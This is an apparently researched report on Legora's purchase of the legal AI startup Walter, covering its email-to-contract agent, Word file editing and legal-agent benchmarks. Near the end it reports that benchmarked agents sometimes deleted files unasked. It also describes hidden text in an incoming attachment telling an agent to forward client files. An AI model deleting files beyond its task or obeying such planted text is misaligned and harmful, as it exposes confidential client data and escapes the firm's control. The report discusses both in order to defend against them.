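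Slower growth is a likely reason. Hanson says Legora had doubled its revenue every quarter for six quarters, but gives recurring revenue of $150 million for the second quarter of 2026, up 50% from the first. Revenue then rose by only about a third, to just over $200 million by October. That would be remarkable growth for almost any company, but it is too slow to support a valuation of 55 times revenue for long, and Legora may have found this out in its negotiations. *Legora is reportedly chasing a $10bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported in August that the company was seeking a valuation of more than $10 billion.

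Still, the March investors' bet had gone well so far. Junestrand had said in January that Legora would "definitely" reach $200 million in recurring revenue by the end of the year, and it got there more than two months early. The $5.55 billion valuation they had agreed to was less than 28 times recurring revenue as of October. David Eckstein, Legora's chief financial officer, seemed aware of what investors would ask next. *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides at $8.8B* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that growth "only counts if the business underneath it holds up", and HedgeCo reports that he pointed to gross margins and retention. Public figures for both would do more to justify the price than another doubling of revenue.

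### Whether the new cash paid for Walter

Little besides the timing supports the guess in The Logic's headline that the March round paid for Walter.

Legora had already raised more than $265 million by the end of October 2025, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Legora Raises $150m at $1.8bn* (2025), including $150 million that arrived only three months before Wilson and Junestrand first spoke. How much was left is not public. Even $50 million, a generous price for a company of nine people, would have been a third of the October money or 9% of the March round. Legora could probably have paid that from either.

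The talks with Walter also began about forty days before Legora announced the round, so Legora was not deciding how to spend money it had just received. But it may well have expected the money. PYMNTS said Legora had more than 600 customers when it relayed the report of funding talks at $6 billion, while Stellar Moments gave 750 in late January. If both counts were up to date, the PYMNTS report came first. Legora was then already discussing the round with investors before Wilson and Junestrand met, and could negotiate with Walter knowing that more cash was likely.

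The higher valuation may have helped Legora buy Walter more than the cash did. If Legora paid in shares, a price of $50 million would have meant giving up nearly 3% of the company at October's valuation, but less than 1% at March's.

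## How Walter's agent worked, from email to edited document

Walter designed its agent to take on work much as a junior colleague would. A lawyer gave it a client's email, and it returned an edited contract and a draft reply. Legaltech Hub has the fullest public description of the product, and Walter's publicity adds some details. Neither gives the exact order of the steps, so the order in the example below is partly a guess.

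### One task from inbox to reply

Suppose the founder from the earlier example wants to buy a hosting service for her software. The supplier sends its standard contract, in which clause 8 limits the supplier's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. She forwards the contract to her lawyer and asks whether to accept it. The lawyer opens the email in Outlook and tells the agent to review the contract against the playbook and prepare a reply.

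The agent began by reading. According to Legaltech Hub, it could see the whole email thread, the attachments and related files from the same matter. If the founder had mentioned four messages earlier that the supplier would hold her customers' data, the lawyer didn't have to repeat it.

Walter's listing in Microsoft's add-in store, which may be for an earlier version, describes more limited access. The add-in could read only the message the lawyer had open. An email usually quotes the messages before it, so the add-in could still read most of a thread, but it would miss a file attached to an earlier message.

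Next, the agent searches iManage for precedents in the firm's approved library or earlier matters. It might find a hosting contract that the firm negotiated for another startup, with a cap of 24 months' fees. It also compares the supplier's contract with the playbook and flags each departure. If, under the playbook, lawyers should ask for at least 24 months, the agent makes a tracked change in the Word file from "12" to "24".

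The agent then makes a blackline against the supplier's original and saves the new version in iManage. Finally, it drafts an email to the founder explaining the change, with the documents attached.

The lawyer reviews all of this and can reject an edit or rewrite the email before sending it. Andrea Alliston of Fasken told Wilbur that somebody has to look at any communication and be comfortable with its advice before it leaves the firm.

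### Delegating a task and reviewing the result

Legaltech Hub calls this pattern "delegate-and-review". The agent works while the lawyer does something else, whereas an assistant inside Word needs the lawyer's attention throughout.

Claude for Word, for example, sits beside the document. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word* explains that a user can ask questions about the open document, or select text and have Claude edit it, with every edit recorded as a tracked change. Such an assistant might handle the liability clause as well as Walter's agent, but the lawyer has to open the right file first and usually writes to the client afterwards.

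A lawyer who delegates to Walter's agent also finds mistakes later. She sees the result only after the agent has taken every step, whereas with an assistant beside the document she sees each edit as it appears and can correct a misunderstanding after one clause. If the agent chose an unsuitable precedent early on, the later edits may all rest on that choice, and the finished contract won't necessarily show it.

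A reviewer therefore needs a record of what the agent did. Walter's listing said that Walter logged all actions and limited access to users with the right permissions. Parlow and Wilson promise a complete audit trail in Legora's product and fixed points where a person must approve the work. By contrast, Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, a notice about its contract tool for Word, warns that Microsoft keeps no logs of users' chats with the tool.

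Other startups had the same idea as Walter. Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026) records a presentation by one of them, Mixus, given eight days after Legora announced the purchase. A lawyer emails a task to the Mixus agent, can copy in colleagues, and receives the finished work by email. The presenter reasoned that lawyers spend most of their day in the inbox and are very hard to persuade to learn a new tool. Walter had learned this when it tried to draw lawyers to a new platform. Competitors can easily copy an email interface, so any lasting advantage had to come from how well the agent did the work.

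### The agent loop

In their post on the day of the deal, Adrian Parlow of Legora and Ryan Wilson of Walter described an "agent loop" of reasoning, action and evaluation that repeats until the task is complete.

In the founder's case, the agent might plan to compare clause 8 with the playbook. It reads the clause and finds that the cap is "subject to Schedule 3", which isn't attached to the email. It can't complete the comparison without the schedule, so it finds it in the matter files and reads it. The schedule excludes all liability for lost data, a more serious problem to raise than the number of months, so the agent goes back to the precedents to look for suitable wording.

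A chained workflow would look for Schedule 3 only if somebody had written that step in advance. But it would treat two similar contracts the same way, while an agent may take different steps for each. This makes the workflow easier to test and its mistakes easier to trace. Parlow and Wilson grant that chained workflows are useful, but don't discuss what firms give up by replacing them.

They mainly argue that legal work will follow software development, where agents had already taken on jobs lasting many hours. Both fields depend on precise text, reuse old material and require keeping track of versions. They write that workers in both fields read, think, write and verify.

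The comparison is weakest at the last step. A coding agent can run the program it has just changed and use failed tests to find errors, but there is no way to run a contract. Software can check that each cross-reference leads to an existing clause, or that a cap meets the playbook's minimum, but whether 24 months of fees is enough for this founder depends on her business and on what a failure would cost her. For questions like that, the agent's "evaluation" is often just a language model assessing its own draft, so a person still has to judge the result.

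### Development inside two law firms

Walter started with work that was relatively easy to check. According to Wilbur, Fasken chose its emerging technology and venture capital group for the first trials because its work was structured and repetitive. When a startup first raises money, for example, its lawyers usually adapt standard documents by changing the names, amounts and dates. Fasken has many good precedents for this, and a lawyer can spot a wrong figure quickly. More complex work would have made an agent unmanageable at that stage.

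It is less clear how long Fasken spent on the agent. Wilbur dates the joint innovation programme to 2024, but Fasken announced only in June 2025 that it was joining, and called the programme a new collaboration that built on the previous year's partnership. Wilbur may be counting from that partnership. If so, Fasken's lawyers had about three months to shape the agent before its launch in September 2025, though they had known the company for much longer. Fasken (2026) wrote that its lawyers had played a key role in developing the assistant.

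McCarthy Tétrault joined days after the launch, so its lawyers could influence only later versions. Legora bought Walter six months later. According to Techcouver, the law firm tried out new features and worked on rules for using the agent, covering risk, accuracy and compliance.

Legora wrote that Walter could revise the product quickly because its forward-deployed engineers worked inside both firms. An engineer sitting beside an associate can learn things that a specification would leave out, such as which of six similar files in iManage the firm uses as its model. The engineer also sees when the associate gives up on the agent and does the job by hand.

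The drawback is that a small company can end up building for the habits of one or two customers. According to its listing, for instance, Walter's add-in supported only US English and compared only Word files, not PDFs. Fasken works in two languages, so the language limit alone would have made it harder to use Walter across the firm. Neither firm has published measurements from the programme, such as hours saved or the share of the agent's edits that lawyers accepted.

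### How Word stores a contract

Much of Walter's sales pitch concerned Word, whose files are harder to edit than they look. A .docx file is a compressed folder of documents written in XML, a format that wraps each piece of content in labelled tags. Microsoft's *Accept all revisions in a word processing document*, a guide for programmers, explains that the body of the document contains paragraphs, each containing one or more runs. A run is a stretch of text with the same formatting.

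A sentence that looks continuous on the page may therefore be split into several pieces in the file. *Building an Agent for Complex Document Drafting and Editing*, an article by engineers at Legora's competitor Harvey, gives the example of making one word bold, which splits a paragraph into three runs (Manazir and Werwath, 2026). A program that searches the runs one at a time for the phrase "**aggregate** liability" won't find it, because the two words are in different runs.

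In a properly formatted contract, Word works out each clause number when it displays the page, using a pointer in the paragraph to a list definition elsewhere in the file. The "8" in front of clause 8 is therefore not part of the clause's text. A cross-reference is usually a field, an instruction to show another paragraph's number. If the lawyer deletes clause 6, Word renumbers the later clauses and can update the fields to match. The reference in the earlier example broke because somebody had typed "clause 9" as ordinary text.

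An agent can easily create the same fault by typing "1." and "2." in front of two new paragraphs. They look like a numbered list, but Word will not renumber them when a lawyer adds a paragraph between them. *WordEval* (Park, Huang et al., 2026), a test of Word-editing agents, uses this example to explain why checking a picture of the page is not enough.

### A liability cap changed from 12 to 24 months

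The founder's contract limits the supplier's liability to "the fees paid in the previous 12 months". After the lawyer or an agent changes the number as a tracked change, the file contains something like this (slightly simplified):

```xml
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t>the fees paid in the previous </w:t></w:r>
  <w:del w:id="1" w:author="A. Lawyer" w:date="2026-02-03T10:15:00Z">
    <w:r><w:delText>12</w:delText></w:r>
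  </w:del>
  <w:ins w:id="2" w:author="A. Lawyer" w:date="2026-02-03T10:15:00Z">
    <w:r><w:t>24</w:t></w:r>
  </w:ins>
  <w:r><w:t> months.</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
```

This illustrates the file format. Walter's code isn't public, so it is unknown how its agent produced such changes.

Here `w:p` marks a paragraph, `w:r` a run and `w:t` its text. The old number stays in the file inside a `w:del` (deletion) tag, next to the new one in a `w:ins` (insertion) tag. Each change has its own identifier. The file standard, in the copy published by docx4java, makes the author and date optional, but lawyers rely on them to see who asked for what.

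If the supplier accepts the change, Word removes the deletion tags and the "12" inside them, then removes the insertion tags but keeps the "24". If the supplier rejects it, Word removes the "24" and restores the "12".

A careless program might replace "12" with "24" without recording a tracked change. The supplier could then miss the edit, or find it in a blackline and suspect that the lawyer had tried to hide it. The program might instead mark all of clause 8 as deleted and insert a new copy. That is a valid tracked change, but the supplier's lawyer then has to reread the whole clause to find one new number. Lawyers prefer what they call surgical redlining, which marks only the words that changed.

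Contracts under negotiation usually contain earlier tracked changes. If the supplier's lawyer had inserted the "12" in the previous round, the new deletion would have to sit inside that insertion, with each change attributed to the lawyer who made it. The standard also covers moved text and changes to formatting, tables and numbering. It can even track the deletion of the invisible mark at the end of a paragraph, which joins that paragraph to the next one.

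An agent can write all these tags itself, but a dedicated tool makes the job much easier. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) compares the two methods on a news article with tracked changes by two editors. Without a tool, the agent spent a dozen steps rebuilding the XML, and at one point its comments file was too malformed for software to read. With a tool that listed the changes and accepted or rejected them by number, it accepted eight and rejected six in a single step. This is one example and favours the paper's own method, but it supports Wilson's claim at the launch that an agent needs a thick layer of tools beneath it.

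### What Markdown leaves out

Many developers avoid the XML by converting the document to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks simple formatting with symbols, such as asterisks around bold words. Language models handle Markdown well. A program can convert the contract, ask the model for a revised version and convert that version back into a Word file.

Standard Markdown cannot represent Word's tracked changes, list definitions or cross-reference fields. The new file may contain the right words, but its clause numbers are now ordinary text, and it has lost the firm's styles and the supplier's earlier edits. Because the model rewrote the whole contract to change one number, it may also have altered other words.

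Some of the meaning can be lost before the model starts editing. In the liability example, a program that ignores the tags reads the cap as "1224 months", while one that skips everything inside them reads "the previous months", with no number. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) report a similar fault in their own software, which silently missed tracked changes, headers and footnotes until an outside test exposed the problem.

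Zhao and colleagues at Amazon also measured the effect of losing colour and highlighting. They gave a language model 76 real policy documents and asked it to list the requirements that each author had marked for special attention. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, with deductions for both missed and wrong requirements. The model scored 0.69 when their own formatting-aware software processed the files, 0.15 when Docling, a widely used converter, processed them, and 0.08 on plain text.

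The task was designed to depend on formatting, so the gap would be much smaller for most questions about a document. But lawyers often highlight terms that the parties still have to agree, and a model that receives the text without the highlighting may treat an unsettled price as final. The converted text looks complete, so the lawyer has no warning that the highlighting is missing.

### Walter's claim and Microsoft's method

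When the agent launched, Lewis said that competing tools converted Word files to Markdown and lost information when regenerating them. He said Walter worked natively in Word and could handle tracked changes, formatting and complex references. He didn't name the competitors or describe any test.

"Natively" could mean that the agent operated Word itself through Microsoft's programming interface, edited the XML directly, or worked on a copy in memory and wrote the changes back. Some conversion is unavoidable, because a language model can't use a Word file until software has turned it into text or images. The software can then either apply small edits to the original file or build a new one from the model's answer, and this difference is the important one. Walter presumably meant that its agent made small edits to the original.

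Microsoft has published a little more about its Legal Agent, which it released as a preview in the United States on 30 April 2026, seven weeks after the Walter deal. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft Launches Its Own Legal Agent For Word*, staff who had come from the legal AI company Robin AI were understood to have been central to it. According to *Word*, a post by the head of Microsoft's Office product group (Chauhan, 2026), the software first turns the contract into a structured representation that keeps its formatting, lists, tables and tracked changes. A separate program with fixed rules then works out the edits and inserts them, so the language model does not have to write every revision itself.

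In the founder's contract, the model would supply the new cap of 24 months. Ordinary code would find the "12", split the run around it and write the two tags with the right author's name. The model could still supply the wrong number, but it would have fewer chances to damage the file. Microsoft says the method also reduces delay and cost, but Chauhan's post gives no test results and doesn't specify which revisions the model still writes directly.

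Microsoft's Legal Agent also converts the contract, but into a form designed to keep what Markdown would lose, so conversion itself isn't the problem. Walter may well have converted contracts in a similar way.

Microsoft gives its software less freedom to choose its own steps than Parlow and Wilson recommend. Microsoft's *Get started with the Legal Agent (Frontier)* explains that the tool first rewrites a playbook as a "skill", a set of instructions arranged by topic, which the lawyer checks and can correct. The tool then reviews the contract one topic at a time, marking a topic green if the contract complies and a shade of red if it needs changes. The lawyer can accept or dismiss each suggested edit, or accept them all at once. For requests outside a playbook review, Microsoft advises users to raise one issue at a time.

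By Parlow and Wilson's definition, the playbook review looks more like a chained workflow than an agent. It also starts with the contract already open in Word, so the lawyer has to handle the email and the reply separately. Walter's agent covered more of the job, but a lawyer assessing the two had more information about Microsoft's, including a list of known weaknesses. As of October 2026, Legal Agent was still a preview, and Microsoft (2026) said it would give details of the general release later.

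Harvey was also working on the structure of Word files by then. Manazir and Werwath, whose article appeared two weeks after the Walter deal, describe an agent that builds a Word document step by step in memory. Harvey's help page *Editing Word Files in Assistant* warns that edits may get worse in documents of about 100 pages or more and that the feature doesn't support advanced Word functions. If Walter was ahead of such competitors in September 2025, it probably didn't have long to benefit from that lead.

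### Tests of Word-editing agents

No independent test of Walter's agent appears to be public, but researchers have tested general-purpose agents on Word files. Those tests give some idea of how hard the job is without a specialised legal product.

Park and colleagues, from the South Korean university KAIST, Microsoft and Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave eight such agents 642 editing tasks. Some asked for one change, such as making a word bold, and others combined several. The researchers used Word to check whether each edit had taken effect in the file's structure and whether the content around it was unchanged. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed 87.1% of the tasks when running the Opus 5 model. The other seven agents passed between 44.5% and 66.7%, and three human participants averaged 82.8%.

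Claude Code, a widely available agent, slightly outperformed people at editing Word files, about eight months after Legora bought Walter partly for its document editing. The difference was larger on the combined tasks, where Claude Code passed 84.4% of them and people passed 69.4%. When Claude Code produced a wrong document, the most common fault was the right object with the wrong setting, such as footnotes numbered 1, 2, 3 instead of a, b, c.

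The researchers wrote short artificial documents for the test, and many of the tasks involved pictures or diagrams, which are rare in contracts. An agent could do well on the test and still struggle with an 80-page agreement that three law firms have edited.

Ding, Park and colleagues (2026), in *WordInferBench*, used real documents from the web and somewhat older models. They removed the formatting from one item in each document and asked an agent to restore it, counting a task as passed only if every setting was right. They gave the instructions in three ways:

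| Instruction | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lists every change | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Names another item to copy | 77.1% | 43.3% |
| Leaves the agent to work out the changes | 40.7% | 34.0% |

The low human scores suggest that the marking was very strict. Claude Code did best when it was given an example to copy and worst when it had to find one itself. Lawyers seldom list every formatting change they want, but they expect a new clause to look like the clauses around it. An agent for law firms therefore has to be good at finding the right example, or have tools that find it.

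*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) examined whether agents leave the rest of a file unchanged when they edit part of it. It tested three products on 170 editing tasks each, covering documents, spreadsheets and presentations. On the 50 hardest tasks, the products returned usable files at least 92% of the time, but no result met every requirement. The automatic checks may have rejected some edits that a person would accept. Each of the hard tasks also required consistent changes to three files, so the failures on them are weak evidence of how agents would handle a simple redline.

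In one of their easier cases, which is closer to contract work, an agent had to change a deadline to 30 days after acceptance. It made the change but left out an existing condition that required a compliant invoice. A lawyer who checked only the new deadline would have approved the edit.

This kind of mistake is a good reason for Walter's agent to have included a blackline with its work. A lawyer who read the blackline would see the missing condition even if the agent had neither tracked the change nor mentioned it in the covering email.

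The only test to use contracts came from Ivo, which sells contract review software and so had an interest in the result. It published what it called an independent comparison of its product, Claude for Word and an experienced lawyer on 19 real contracts. Lawyers scored the work without knowing who or what had produced it, using criteria that included surgical redlining and formatting. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) reported that the human lawyer scored 4.56 out of 10, Ivo 4.52 and Claude for Word 3.50. Ivo said the gaps between its product and Claude were largest in surgical redlining and legal judgement.

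That is some evidence that a specialised product could still edit contracts better than a general one in April 2026, when Claude for Word was running Opus 4.6. But Ivo had an incentive to publish a test in which it did well, and the report gives no separate scores for redlining. The lawyer's mark of less than five out of ten suggests that the judges disagreed with much of what all three did.

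## How reliable AI agents are at legal work

On the day of the deal, Parlow and Wilson predicted that agents would complete complex legal work from start to finish in 2026. By December the best agents could do much of this work, but on a strict test built by Legora's rival Harvey, the top-scoring agent got at least one required point wrong in about three out of four tasks.

### The argument from software

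Parlow and Wilson base their prediction on how AI progressed in programming. They say AI tools could complete a line of code in 2021, edit whole files by 2023 and finish tasks of several hours by 2025. They place legal AI one cycle behind, with simple questions about documents in 2023, multi-step workflows in 2025 and agents in 2026. They expect law to follow because it resembles software, including in having almost no tolerance for mistakes.

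The main objection is that nobody can test a contract by running it, as a programmer can with code. This problem affects training AI models as well as checking their work. Developers can give a model thousands of programming problems and reward the solutions that pass automatic tests. Legal drafting has no comparable test, so progress in law might be slower.

Legal mistakes can also be harder to fix than software bugs. A software company can often fix a bug the morning after a release, but a lawyer needs the other side's agreement to correct a signed contract.

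Parlow and Wilson respond to concerns about reliability by pointing to the human checkpoints and audit trail in Legora's product. This is reasonable, since law firms check junior lawyers' work in a similar way. But a coding agent can check its work by running tests hundreds of times in an afternoon, and no partner will review a draft that often. The audit trail mostly helps after somebody has noticed a mistake.

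### The 12-hour figure

Parlow and Wilson also write that AI can complete software tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The figure matches one from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has models attempt them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

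The 12-hour figure therefore refers to a 50% success rate, which Parlow and Wilson don't mention. They give the figure straight after praising Claude Opus 4.5, but it belongs to that model's successor, Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentary on METR's data, puts Opus 4.5's horizon at only about 4.9 hours. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to about 70 minutes.

METR's formula gives the chances for other lengths of task:

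p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which would give the model about a 74% chance of completing a two-hour software task.

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 61 hours. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the estimate drops to 7 hours 11 minutes when the calculation includes only tasks METR has kept private.

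METR's tasks are also neater than most legal work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, whereas a lawyer often relies on earlier conversations with the client. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scored on their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. Lawyers have to judge a contract as a whole. But METR also found that agents improved similarly fast in other fields, though from different starting levels, which gives Parlow and Wilson some support.

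For software, their claim now looks modest. Metavert lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, as completing tasks of about 17 hours with 50% success and tasks of about 3 hours with 80% success. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has very few tasks that long.

### Four tests on legal tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. In January 2026, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a benchmark of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The benchmark comes from Mercor, which sells evaluations and training data to AI developers. Mercor (2026) says Harvey gave early feedback on the legal part.

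The 160 law tasks were set in 12 invented projects, each with about 161 files as well as email, chat and a calendar. Experts estimated that a professional would need 2.4 hours for the average law task. An agent passed a task only if it met every criterion, usually four or five. Gemini 3 Flash marked the results, and it agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 sample judgements. It was also tested, and had the highest pass rate in law, at 25.9%. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that Parlow and Wilson praised, passed 20.2%.

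Newer models score far higher. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* lists GPT-6 Astra first at 73.4%. Mercor has also revised the benchmark. It cut the law tasks to 80, according to its *APEX-Agents 1.1*, and stopped rewarding noncommittal answers. The old and new scores may therefore not be strictly comparable, but the improvement is probably too large for the revision to explain. Legal agents can evidently improve quickly even though a contract can't be run like code.

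APEX-Agents has little to do with Walter's specialty, though. Only 20 of the original law tasks required a file instead of a typed answer. Across all three professions, just two of the 480 tasks involved editing an existing text document.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) tests work closer to what Walter was selling. Harvey released it in May 2026, at first without a ranking, according to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026). In one task, the agent reads a target company's contracts and writes a report on which of them restrict a sale of the company. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. A sample task described in Mercor's *Harvey LAB* has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues.

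Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) reported the first results in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of the tasks at a cost of about $51 each. Opus 4.6, the model behind the 12-hour figure, passed 4.2%. Harvey's marking is much stricter than a 50% success rate, so the two results don't measure the same thing. Still, a model that could complete half of some day-long programming tasks rarely produced a complete piece of legal work.

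Two companies that specialise in testing AI models now run LAB on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), dated 19 November, two language models marked the work, and Gemini 4 Argon came first, passing 27.1% of the tasks. Meta's Muse Ember came second with 25% at 12 cents a task, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5% of the tasks at more than $19 each. A company like Legora, which buys its models from others, could save a lot of money by choosing well.

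Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses three models as judges and gives no credit for work that contains a serious hallucination, meaning a statement the source documents don't support. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led in early December with 20.8%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the individual criteria, slightly more than Astra for Law, but it averaged 1.7 serious hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%.

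Vals AI also found that the software that passed Word files to the judges had dropped the tracked changes, so the judges couldn't see what the agent had inserted or deleted. Vals AI fixed this, and Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been caused by flaws in the benchmark.

Harvey has an interest in these results because low scores for language models on their own help it sell software built around them. Legora makes the same sales argument. Outside testers have since found low scores too, but they used Harvey's tasks and criteria. Neither Harvey's first results nor the Vals AI ranking includes a score for a human lawyer, so it is hard to say how an associate would have done on the same tasks.

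The third benchmark, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), tests agents on questions about American law that practising lawyers wrote and reviewed. Agents can search case law and the web. According to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, the ranking uses 208 questions and GPT-5.4 judges the answers. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon gave every required point in its answers to 55.8% of the questions. Gemini 3 Flash, the January leader on Mercor's law tasks, did so for 18.3%. Every model did worse when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities, such as courts that disagree.

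In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), Thomson Reuters, which competes with Legora, reports a test of its own agent, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer six hours on average. The agent finished each in under eight minutes. Experienced attorneys found its answer stronger than an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks, so the expert's was at least as good on the rest. Thomson Reuters could choose which results to publish, but this is the only one of the four tests that compares an agent's work directly with an expert's.

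| | APEX-Agents (law) | Harvey's LAB | Legal Research Bench | CoCounsel Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by | Mercor | Harvey | Vals AI | Thomson Reuters |
| Tasks | 160, later 80 | 120 | 208 | 50 |
| Judges | A language model | Two or three language models | A language model | Attorneys |
| First best score | 25.9%, Gemini 3 Flash (January) | 7.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 (May) | – | – |
| Later best score | 73.4%, GPT-6 Astra | 27.1%, Gemini 4 Argon (Vals AI); 20.8%, Astra for Law 6.2 (Artificial Analysis) | 55.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon | Stronger than the expert's answer on nearly 40% of tasks |

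The gap between 73% on Mercor's law tasks and 27% on Harvey's may be due in large part to the number of criteria per task. In the Vals AI run, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of individual criteria. If it missed criteria at random, it would pass about 86% of tasks with four criteria, 27% of those with 35 and 12% of those with 57. Equally careful work can therefore get very different scores on the two benchmarks.

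Vals AI defends all-or-nothing marking by arguing that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, since it may read well while leaving out something critical. The danger depends on the omission, and a lawyer might fix a small one in five minutes. A firm deciding whether to buy an agent would therefore learn more from a list of the points the agent missed than from its overall score.

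### Errors over many steps

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a job. Suppose an agent has to get ten things right between the client's email and the reply, including finding the latest draft, choosing a precedent and changing the correct clause. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets all ten right about 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of ten). At 95% per step, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. If the job has twenty steps, that falls to about 36%.

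This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches any. In practice, errors are often linked. Alexander warns that an early mistake can carry through research, analysis and drafting. If errors cluster, more jobs will have no errors than the calculation predicts, but the rest will have several each.

Vidgen and colleagues found something similar when they ran each agent eight times on every task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24% of tasks on an average run. If the runs had been independent, it would have passed about 89% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. It passed only 36.7% at least once, because it kept failing the same tasks. An agent that checks its own work may likewise miss the same error twice.

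Self-checking still seems to help. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that reviewed a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that skipped review scored 1.2 points lower. These are large differences when the best model scored only 7.1%. But the agents chose whether to check, so better agents may have checked more often.

Review by a lawyer can make an agent's work more reliable. An agent that is 95% reliable at each of ten steps gets the finished work right about 60% of the time. That rises to about 78% if a lawyer finds and fixes half of its errors, and to about 90% if she fixes four out of five.

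An agent saves a lawyer time only if she can review its work faster than she could do the task herself. Suppose a task takes her 2.4 hours, the estimate for Mercor's law tasks, and she has to redo every one that the agent fails. With January's best agent, which succeeded on 25.9% of tasks, she would save time only if each review took less than about 37 minutes. With a success rate of 73.4%, she could spend up to an hour and 45 minutes. An agent that often fails can therefore still be worth using if the lawyer can recognise the failures.

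### Invented citations and bad edits

The best-known failures of legal AI are citations to court decisions that don't exist. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by the citations when questioned. Courts have since penalised other lawyers for similar filings.

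These cases involve legal research, which fails in a different way from contract editing. Anyone with a case-law database can find out that a decision was invented, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to check. Alexander considers it more dangerous when the system cites a real case for something the case does not support, because a quick check will show that the case exists. To catch the error, a reviewer has to read the cited passage.

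*RCBSF* (2026) proposes a system of several AI agents for revising contracts and measures two kinds of error: changing a clause that posed no risk, and trying to fix a risky clause but leaving the problem in place. When the researchers withheld the exact text that needed changing, the editing agent often altered unrelated clauses with similar keywords.

In the founder's hosting contract, an agent might raise the liability cap to 24 months but leave in place the schedule that excludes all liability for lost data. The redline would look tidy and contain nothing invented. Perhaps nobody would notice the mistake until the supplier lost the data, and any dispute might settle privately. An agent could therefore make expensive mistakes in contracts for years without appearing in a sanctions order, so court sanctions are a poor guide to the reliability of a product like Walter's.

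### Access to email and client files

An agent can also do harm by seeing or sending information it shouldn't. Lawyers must keep their clients' information confidential, even from most other clients of the same firm. If the law firm advising the founder also acts for one of her competitors, it may have set up an information barrier, often called an ethical wall, that stops each client's lawyers from opening the other's files.

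An agent that searched the whole document management system for precedents could get around that barrier without anyone intending it. It might find the competitor's hosting contract, which has a better liability cap and shows the price the competitor paid, and copy the liability clause into the founder's draft. It is safest to give the agent only the access rights of the lawyer who assigned the task, and to check them again at every search because barriers change. A firm may want to limit the agent further, to the current matter and a library of approved precedents with the client details removed.

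An agent's memory needs the same limits. Parlow and Wilson promise agents that remember earlier positions and client preferences between sessions. This is useful when the agent works for the same client again, but it must not use a negotiating position it remembers from the competitor's deal when working on the founder's.

Vidgen and colleagues recorded 36 runs out of 30,720 in which an agent deleted files without being asked to. That is only about one run in 850, but a large firm might run an agent thousands of times a week. The firm can remove the danger by letting the agent read files but not delete them, and by having it save each edit as a new version.

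Incoming email is another weak point, because anyone can send it. Someone on the other side of a deal could hide text in an attachment telling the agent to forward the client's files. A language model may treat such text as an instruction from the lawyer. A firm can reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve the message, recipients and attachments before the agent sends anything outside the firm.

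The language model usually runs on someone else's computers. Elliot Katz, the chief executive of the email-agent startup Mixus, told the Stanford CodeX meeting that his company had a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, meaning that the model maker doesn't keep the client's data after processing it. Katz also thought it was basically settled that using an AI vendor doesn't destroy attorney-client privilege, the rule that protects a client's communications with a lawyer from disclosure in court. His reason was that firms have long used outside companies to review documents. A participant replied that some firms remained very cautious about this.

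The law firm, by contrast, needs to keep records. A useful log shows who assigned the task, which files the agent opened, what it changed and who approved the result. The log also contains confidential information, so it needs the same access limits as the client's files.

Approval before sending is the most important of these controls and the easiest to do badly. Some of Mixus's customers require at least one partner to sign off before AI work goes to a client, and the software can hold the work back until then. A participant at the same meeting objected that overworked people approve things without reading them, and said that even federal judges had done this with AI-written material. Katz answered that the reviewer's name is recorded, so reviewers feel the same pressure to be careful that associates feel today.

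That pressure is real, but the record shows only who approved the work, not whether they read it. A firm could test its reviewers by occasionally planting an error in a draft and seeing whether anyone catches it before the draft goes out.

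## What happened to Walter's software, staff and customers

Legora planned to rebuild Walter's technology into its own platform, employ all nine of Walter's people and take over Walter's clients. Nine months later, there is good public information about Walter's two known clients, less about the software and very little about the staff.

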